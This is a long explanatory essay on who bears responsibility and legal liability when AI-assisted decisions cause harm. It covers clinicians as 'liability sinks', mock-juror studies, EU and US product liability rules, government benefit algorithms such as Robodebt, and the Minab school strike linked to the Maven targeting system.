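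Even an accurate log can also shift blame onto junior staff. It records each click an official makes, but usually nothing about the manager who gave her 1,000 cases a shift. Entries should include working conditions and authorisation so that she does not become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. For one patient in the Vietnamese trial, a clinician dismissed or was unsure about five alerts that came within six hours before the disease became severe. Shown alone, those five look like negligence. But the same patient's record also contained 20 false alarms, and a forum should see all of them before it judges the five. (The clinician was evaluating alerts for the study and was not treating the patient.)

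Logs can expose a missing review, but they cannot prove that a review was genuine. A denial signed after 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody considered the case. Longer times are harder to interpret, because an experienced doctor may see what matters in six seconds, while a distracted one may leave the screen open for five minutes during a phone call. Written reasons are not proof either, because officials can paste the same one into every file, and software can now write a different one for each. To find out whether overseers use their time to catch errors, an organisation still has to plant errors in the cases they review.

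## Who can be made to pay or be punished

A good log can show that a doctor saw a wrong score for six seconds, and who chose the screen design that hid the fault, but who pays depends on legal rules that mostly predate AI. Those rules may override the division of responsibility that a hospital, an agency or an armed force had planned. An injured patient's lawyer looks for the defendant whose liability is easiest to prove, regardless of the responsibilities set out in the safety case.

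### The doctor as the easiest defendant

In England and Wales, the defendant in a claim over AI-assisted care is usually the doctor, according to *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). A negligence claim against the doctor concerns one decision about one patient. A claim against the software's maker requires proof of a defect in a system that few experts can examine, and those experts are expensive. Suing the doctor also allows the claimant to recover money from the hospital, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself (vicarious liability). The claimant must still prove that the doctor was at fault.

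Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a liability sink, after the heat sink that draws heat out of a machine. She absorbs the liability for a recommendation she did not help produce and cannot fully check. In their example, a doctor receives a system's recommendation of insulin for a diabetic patient without knowing that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, describes himself in his declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink". The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns damages rather than blame.

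The doctor can ask a court to make the software's maker contribute to the damages. But she has to prove that the maker is liable, which is as hard for her as for the patient, and the maker may have excluded such claims by contract. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training. This claim fits better than one about a single bad decision when the hospital gave one doctor too many cases or never tested the software on its own patients, but it takes more evidence.

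American makers of drugs and devices have a further defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. A maker normally has to warn the people its product might hurt, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices it can meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment. If courts apply the doctrine to a risk score like the one in Bern, a line in the manual about old blood tests might protect the maker from a failure-to-warn claim, even if the screen never showed how old the tests were.

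Engineers rank warnings near the bottom of their order of safety measures, but under this doctrine a warning can end part of the maker's liability. The doctrine generally does not protect the maker against a claim that the design was defective, and a vague warning is not adequate. Its reasoning also suits drugs better than software. A doctor who reads that a drug can damage the kidneys can check her patient's kidneys, but a notice that a model "may be inaccurate" does not tell her what to check.

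A maker may have a stronger defence if its device went through the FDA's full premarket approval, because the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law then blocks many state-law claims. Most AI devices have reached the market by less demanding routes, which generally leave those claims open.

### Sharing the cost with developers

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that clinicians and software companies should share moral responsibility. One objection they answer is that nobody needs to worry about the clinician because the hospital pays. They reply that a lawsuit still harms the clinician personally and professionally, and that a company with no liability has little reason to make its system safer than its profits require. No regulator can strike off a software company as it can a bad doctor.

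The other objection is that the doctor is in charge and should catch bad advice. Smith and colleagues reply that the hospital bought the system because it can process more information than she can. If she rejects its advice, she may be wrong, and she has no way to find out. This argument is persuasive when the recommendation is opaque, but less so when the screen shows that the system's score relies on a 22-hour-old blood test, because she can then distrust the score without understanding the model.

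Moral arguments of this kind don't determine how compensation should be paid. Lawton and colleagues report a proposal for an insurance pool to compensate patients. Clinicians and developers would both pay premiums set by actuaries. Patients would be paid sooner, and doctors would have less reason to fear lawsuits. But if every developer paid the same premium, the careful ones would subsidise the careless, so premiums would have to depend on each system's record of harm.

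Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, would keep negligence law but spell out the precautions. American courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that people cannot see, Htin argues, the cost of having a doctor verify each result is practically infinite, and the formula stops working.

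That is true of verifying each result, but a hospital can take other precautions. Testing radiologists with 93 planted errors takes about 15 and a half hours, which would cost £2,325 at £150 an hour. If the test had a 1 per cent chance of preventing a missed tumour that would cost £500,000 in damages, *P* × *L* would be £5,000, more than the cost of the test, so skipping it would be negligent under the formula. These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate its own.

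Htin would also presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer had followed a recognised risk standard. This would spare patients much of the burden of proving negligence. It could also reward paperwork, since a company can document every step of a standard and still release a bad model.

### What mock jurors hold against a doctor

Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system advised a doctor on a treatment that then harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany,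 where the opinions of court-appointed medical experts are often decisive.

The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The averages look like this when sorted by the dose the patient received:

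| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US public (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The American participants rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.29 points more reasonable when the doctor gave the standard dose, whatever the AI advised. A doctor who follows advice to give a nonstandard dose therefore gains 0.42 points and loses 0.29, which is why participants judged accepting and rejecting such advice about equally. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose loses both, a total of 0.71 points. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so even this doctor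 did not look plainly unreasonable.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. Their result is less encouraging for anyone who wants doctors to catch AI's errors, because doctors take the greatest legal risk when they overrule a conventional recommendation from the AI, even though they may have an excellent reason to do so.

The effect looks larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Just over 56 per cent of these jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found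 it.

Information about the software's errors helped the radiologist. When the software had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often its negative results were wrong. A hospital that measures its software's errors can therefore use the figures to defend its staff as well as to set alarms.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which the same research group varied the workflow. The 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overlooked a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked both before and after it.

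The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, so the second look made no difference to the patient. Jurors apparently gave credit for visible effort. That is reasonable, but a hospital could adopt double reading mainly to have a record to show in court. There is still little evidence that recording a first opinion makes doctors more accurate.

All these participants read short summaries on their own. Real jurors hear competing experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But settlements depend on what lawyers expect a jury to do. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed radiologists who use a tool that looks for brain bleeds, and 21 of 65 were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. A hospital that tells its staff to disagree freely with an AI is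 asking them to take a legal risk. It could reduce that risk, for example by promising in writing to support staff who have reasons for overriding it.

### Makers that accept liability

Some makers accept liability when their systems work without a clinician. Digital Diagnostics, an American company formerly called IDx, makes a system that checks eye images for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, without a specialist reading the images. Imaging Technology News reports that the company bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients. The company also welcomed the American Medical Association's position that autonomous systems come with a responsibility to manage liability, in *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*.

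The usual suggestion is to assign liability according to how autonomous the tool is. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) describes a version in which the developer is liable when someone uses an autonomous tool correctly, while the clinician is liable for assistive tools because she can assess the case independently. This assumes that clinicians can do so in practice. It also gives developers another reason to call a product assistive and keep a nominal human reviewer, whose presence may already exempt the product from review as a medical device.

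A company can accept liability more easily for a narrow product. If the product tests for one disease in one kind of image, the company can measure the error rate and estimate what mistakes will cost. This is much harder for the maker of a general assistant that helps with anything a doctor types.

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board but was speaking for himself, asked who would be liable if a refill caused harm. Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). "We will take the risk," its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK.

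This is a clearer promise than most makers give, but software has no legal personality and cannot be sued, so the policy has to cover the company or a doctor who works for it. Its value depends on its limits and exclusions. It also deals only with money. After a dangerous refill, a board can take away a doctor's licence, whereas an insurer can only raise the premium or cancel the cover.

The arrangement has had little testing. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. As long as a doctor signs off on each request, an injured patient can sue that doctor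 in the ordinary way.

In a newer and more troubling Utah pilot, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne creams and gels since October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. After the first 500 patients, a physician needs to check only 10 per cent of prescriptions, once a month. The stakes are low with acne creams, but most patients will get a prescription in the name of a clinician who never saw their case.

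In these pilots, Utah agrees not to enforce certain professional rules against the companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists parts of the state's telehealth, pharmacy and medical practice laws among those Utah has set aside for the newer pilots. The agreements bind the regulator and presumably leave patients free to sue.

### Europe's new product liability rules

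The European Union's new Product Liability Directive moves liability towards makers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. A patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can consider a system's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced.

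Most patients would still be unable to prove a defect in an AI system, so the directive helps them with evidence. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it holds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. A further presumption applies when a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut this presumption. Htin describes it as if technical complexity alone were enough.

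The most important provision for liability sinks prevents a maker from reducing what it owes a patient because a third party, such as the doctor, also contributed to the harm. The maker also cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. A patient whose doctor accepted a defective score can claim the full amount from the maker, so the doctor is no longer the obvious person to sue first. The maker may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

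The protection is narrower outside medicine. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss. A family that loses its benefits because of a faulty model therefore cannot use the directive to recover the money. Makers can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred, but patients cannot rely on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to establish this presumption until the postponed duties apply.

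England and Wales keep the older approach, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Lawton and colleagues explain that software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Act, and that courts assess defects as of the time of supply, so later updates are not covered. The maker of a program could therefore be strictly liable in Ireland, while in England the doctor who used the same program could be the easiest person to sue.

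### When the defendant is a government agency

Citizens can often get a government decision reversed, but getting compensation for the harm it did is much harder. In England, a court on judicial review can quash an unlawful refusal of a family's benefits and make the agency decide again. The family is not entitled to damages just because the refusal was unlawful, and usually has to show a separate wrong, such as a breach of human rights. A family that was evicted while it waited may therefore win its unpaid benefits but get no compensation for the eviction.

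In the EU, the GDPR fills part of this gap. People can claim compensation for financial loss or distress from any organisation that breaches it, including public agencies. After the SCHUFA ruling, an agency whose officials merely repeat a score may be making unlawful automated decisions and could therefore face such claims. Each claimant must still prove actual harm.

American states are immune from most damages claims in federal court. Officials can be sued personally, but they have qualified immunity unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. The victims of Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, tried to overcome these immunities in two lawsuits.

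Grant Bauserman and others sued Michigan's unemployment agency in state court. The agency had taken Bauserman's tax refunds over a fraud he had not committed. It later returned the money, but he also sought damages, arguing that the state had taken his property without due process. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could recover damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution, since no other adequate remedy existed. A few months later the state agreed to pay $20 million in public money. The complaints were by then about seven years old.

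In *Cahoo*, five claimants sued officials and contractors that had worked on MIDAS, including FAST Enterprises and SAS, under a federal civil rights law that applies to people acting with state authority. The claims against the contractors survived an early motion to dismiss, although a software company would normally reply that it only sold a product. In 2019 a federal appeals court also refused to dismiss the due process claim against the officials. These rulings only gave the claimants a chance to prove their case, and the litigation does not appear to have ended in a damages award against any contractor.

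*Cahoo* also shows why it is hard to hold contractors liable. The constitutional wrong was taking money without proper notice or a hearing. An agency decides what notice to send and when to seize a refund, so a contractor can argue that it only built what the agency ordered. The agency is better placed to recover money from the contractor, if it negotiated a right to do so. Governments also settle large claims from public funds, as Australia did over its Robodebt scheme, so the officials and the makers may not bear the cost.

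### What a commander has to have known

Military law can punish individuals more severely, but it requires proof of their state of mind. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that a military commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that those forces were committing crimes or were about to. The prosecutor must also show that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the treaty.

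A commander can be held responsible under the "should have known" standard only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If analysts pass on a false target from a system's list in good faith, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent, however bad the system was.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly with attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for that crime, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander's knowledge that a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases would not settle the question of guilt, because the law of war tolerates some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

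When liability depends on what a person knew, people also have a reason to avoid testing. If an exercise shows that analysts let half the planted false targets through, a prosecutor could use the result against the commander who ran it, while a commander who never ran the exercise would have less to explain. Armed forces can remove this advantage by ordering the test and disciplining anyone who skips it.

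States pay the victims of combat mainly when they choose to. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities during wartime. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for military acts. Bereaved families and injured soldiers have therefore sued the companies that supply the military.

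### Suing a military contractor

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it useless under water. The government's contract had required it to open that way. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks such a suit if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The court contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The air conditioner's maker can add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so it has no such defence.

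The third condition is somewhat like the learned intermediary doctrine, since warning an informed buyer helps protect the maker from claims by the person who gets hurt. The condition at least gives the maker a reason to disclose faults.

A lower court went further in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system, alleging defects in its design. The Navy's investigation had found that the Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. The federal appeals court in San Francisco dismissed both sets of claims. It reasoned that in war the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against, and that suits against weapons makers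 would impose that duty indirectly. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran.

On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this kind of protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). The contractor Fluor worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where army policy required contractors to hire Afghans. In 2016 one of those hired, Ahmad Nayeb, built a suicide bomb on the base and killed five people. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The army found that Fluor had broken its instructions by letting Nayeb take tools he didn't need and walk about unescorted for nearly an hour. Lower courts still dismissed Hencely's negligence suit, reasoning that state law did not apply to combat activities under military command.

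The Supreme Court disagreed by six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law blocks such a suit only if the conduct can reasonably count as the military's own. The government had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told the company to leave them unsupervised. A contractor is therefore protected when it does what the government directed, but it may be sued for conduct the government did not authorise. Hencely's suit can continue, though he still has to prove that Fluor was negligent.

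The majority did not mention *Koohi*. The result in *Koohi* might survive, since firing the missiles was the Navy's decision, but its broader reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Hencely*. The Congressional Research Service wrote in August 2026 that the ruling displaced the tests of several other appeals courts, and that Congress could restore a wider shield or restrict it further.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state juries should not judge how wars are fought. Fluor plans to blame the military for clearing Nayeb, a former member of the Taliban, to work on the base. Its lawyers may therefore demand secret documents and cross-examine officers about a policy that deliberately accepted some risk. The court might also have to apply Afghan law, and a contractor that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to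 do what a commander needs. The majority replied that courts have heard claims arising from war since 1804 and that Congress can grant contractors immunity.

No court seems to have applied *Hencely* to targeting software yet, so what follows is inference. Suppose software lists a family home as a weapons store, and a commander approves the strike. If the Pentagon chose the alarm threshold after the maker explained how many civilian buildings it would flag, a suit over that threshold will probably fail because it challenges a government decision. If the Pentagon bought a standard product, and the maker's coding error swapped two sets of coordinates, the suit could probably go ahead because, as with the air conditioner, the government didn't ask for the defect. A maker that knew its product confused homes with depots and didn't warn the government would fail *Boyle*'s third condition.

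The maker's best argument is that an officer approved the target, which made the strike the military's own act. If a court accepted this, an approval that took 20 seconds could protect the company that made the error. Signing off on a decision in a hospital exposes the overseer to liability, but an officer's approval could leave no one liable, because the family can seldom sue the commander or the state. Under *Hencely*, a court could respond to the maker's argument by asking whether the suit challenges the decision to strike or the faulty code behind it.

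Alito's worries carry more weight for targeting software than they did for guards and tool sheds. To decide whether the software or the officer caused the deaths, a court would need the intelligence file, which the government could refuse to release as a state secret. That is a good reason for Congress to set up a separate route to compensation, but a weak reason to shield a company from liability if it ignored its instructions.

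### One fault in three products

Suppose a company sells a data component with a single faulty line of code that stamps any undated record with today's date, so that old information looks new. Three products use the component, and none of the buyers asked for this behaviour or knew about it.

A hospital's software treats a normal blood test from the day before as new, so the patient's risk score stays low, and the patient's circulation fails. In England, the patient's lawyer would probably start with the doctor. The doctor has a good defence if the screen showed the wrong date, and the patient may then sue the hospital for failing to test the software. In an EU country, if the software reached the market after 9 December 2026, the patient could sue its maker without proving carelessness. Putting a false date on a medical record is a clear defect, and a mistake by the doctor would not reduce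 the award. In the United States, a warning in the manual might defeat a claim for failure to warn but probably not one for defective design.

A benefits agency treats last year's payslips as current, and an official refuses a family's claim. A tribunal can look at the payslips and restore the benefit within months, which is a better remedy than the patient will get. The product liability rules do not provide compensation for the missed rent, but a claim under the GDPR might, because the agency used inaccurate data. In Michigan, the family would have no constitutional claim like Bauserman's if it had received proper notice and a hearing, because due process protects the procedure and does not guarantee a correct result.

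Suppose software gives a two-year-old report of weapons in a building a recent date, and a commander approves a strike on what is now a block of flats. Because the commander believed the report, a war crimes charge is very unlikely, though a superior could reprimand or remove an officer who skipped an obvious check. The state can offer a payment without admitting liability. If the software company is American, *Hencely* suggests that relatives of those killed could sue it, since nobody in government authorised the false date. They would first have to learn that software had supplied the date, and after some strikes even the military has been unable to tell whether AI was involved.

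## How responsibility was traced after harm in three cases

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched their war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab because a military database still listed the building as part of a naval base. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a comparable failure in government. The nearest healthcare case is an American lawsuit over software that allegedly helped an insurer stop paying for nursing care. All three cases raise the questions of which design choice mattered, who could have caught the error, who took the blame, who investigated, and what the victims received.

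### The school in Minab

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's military. People briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

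| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | A fence, new walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | The Pentagon cuts several civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's from ten people to one | Unnamed officials and former staff |
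| Late February 2026 | Planners rush to finalise targets, and software cuts much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes | Unnamed officials |
| Late February 2026 | Commanders set aside warnings that target records are years old | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawk missiles hit the school during lessons | Missile fragments, video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, UN investigators |

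The Pentagon has published none of its findings, so the middle rows rely on unnamed sources whose motives readers cannot check. Some of these sources took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and should know what it found. But people inside the military and the intelligence agencies also have an interest in who is blamed.

The missing link between the analyst's tool and the target database was probably the design choice that mattered most. Someone had noticed the change seven years before the strike, but the note never reached the people who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Drawing on CNN's reporting, Aydogan (2026) recounts in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts also updated the records of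 mobile and more dangerous targets first. That order makes sense in any given week because a missile launcher can move overnight, but over ten years it means that nobody checks the records of buildings.

A late check would have been feasible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing a current satellite image with an old one takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Some sites would take longer, but this one was easier to assess because it had painted walls and a football pitch.

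Several people could have caught the error before the launch, since imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all handle a target on its way to approval. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer who relied on the same old classification would have found nothing wrong. Civilian-harm staff might have looked at the neighbourhood as well as the target, but none of them reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine in recent years, though not compulsory. The officials who described the investigation do not know whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

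### What Maven's users expected

Staff plan and command operations with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. The school went into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and ended up among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

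A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. This may well be a correct reading of the contract. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They also said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract. Analysts who select targets are unlikely to have read it. A maker that knows about this difference in understanding can address it, for example by showing the age of the latest image beside each target.

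After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. Adding this safeguard shows that the check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective. It is unknown whether the Pentagon had asked for such a check before the war, and the answer would matter a great deal in any lawsuit against Palantir.

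CNN's sources describe a different failure, in which the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in one system while users of another assumed that no warning meant no problem. The warnings may also have been too common to help. Much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old, so a commander who saw the same alert on hundreds of records could not have told which one covered a school. A rule that kept every record off the strike list until someone had checked a recent image would have worked better than another alert.

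President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike, although Iran has no Tomahawks. Critics blamed AI within days. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials then blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, and said that software comparing old and new images could have spotted the new walls. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that tied the cuts in civilian protection to the strike.

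The argument over whether humans or AI were to blame confuses two errors. People misclassified the building, or failed to reclassify it, long before Maven handled the record. AI is relevant to the later failure to catch that mistake, because it helped staff produce a long list quickly and some of them trusted it to do checks it did not do. No one appears to have been publicly charged or disciplined for either error.

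### An unpublished report and a UN finding

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official said a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace it. That is a reasonable defence, since the agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But Central Command, which had carried out the strike, received the general's findings in April and then held on to them.

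In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished at least until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have come out since. The official cause was still unstated on 22 November, when the Russian site 72news.ru relayed an article from *The Atlantic* in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). The same item describes a March order from Hegseth that no congressional delegation could get help to visit the region without his personal approval. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could still delay by not declaring it complete. Officials say it has been nearly finished for months.

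The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base. It also found that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials who spoke to American reporters stress the old classification.

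"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department both rejected the findings without addressing the evidence about the building. The White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had left the council that appointed the mission (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

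Recklessness is generally not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. Just Security, writing before the UN report, thought a war crimes conviction unlikely because nobody in the targeting chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. CNN's later account strengthens the case for recklessness, but being warned that a record is old is not the same as being warned that it describes a school. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge because it covers negligence, but it applies only to people in uniform. An officer who failed to check a date could be charged, but not the civilian defence secretary who cut the staff or the company that built the software. The most likely defendant would therefore be someone with fairly little control over how the work was organised.

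The United States has announced no compensation for the families. The journalist Jeremy Scahill, whose outlet had interviewed survivors and parents, was asked in October whether there had been any word of compensation, and he said no on WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people it had supposedly overpaid. A computer compared the income people had reported with their annual income from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the computer divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

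Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full A$500 for 13 fortnights. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her annual income is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been

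500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

so the computer finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The method is right if she earns the same amount all year, but many people on unemployment benefit don't, because they claim it when they lose work. It can also miss real overpayments. If someone hides A$1,300 earned in a single fortnight, averaging spreads it out at A$50 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit at all.

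Robodebt used simple arithmetic, with the same formula for everyone, and no machine learning. It still matters for AI because people often blame opaque models for failures of accountability, and this scheme ran for years without one. An explanation of how the computer reached its result would not have helped the woman in the example, because the method was easy to explain but still produced the wrong result.

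The important design choice was to remove the official who used to check mismatches. Before Robodebt, staff normally investigated them and could require an employer to provide pay records. They sometimes averaged income, but usually as a last resort. Staff handled roughly 20,000 cases a year, whereas the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak.

The letters in effect made recipients do the checking. Recipients had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights, sometimes several years earlier and from employers that had since closed. The first letters did not even include the phone number of the team that handled the scheme. Recipients met only some of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. They had a strong reason to get the answer right, but they often lacked the old payslips and could not stop the process themselves. The government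 had the legal power to demand the records from employers but had largely stopped using it.

Many people saw the problem early. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not ask the tribunal's higher tier to review the ruling, which could eventually have taken the case to court, and it kept using averages for everyone else. When one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government recalculated it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded that an average alone could not prove a debt in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized.

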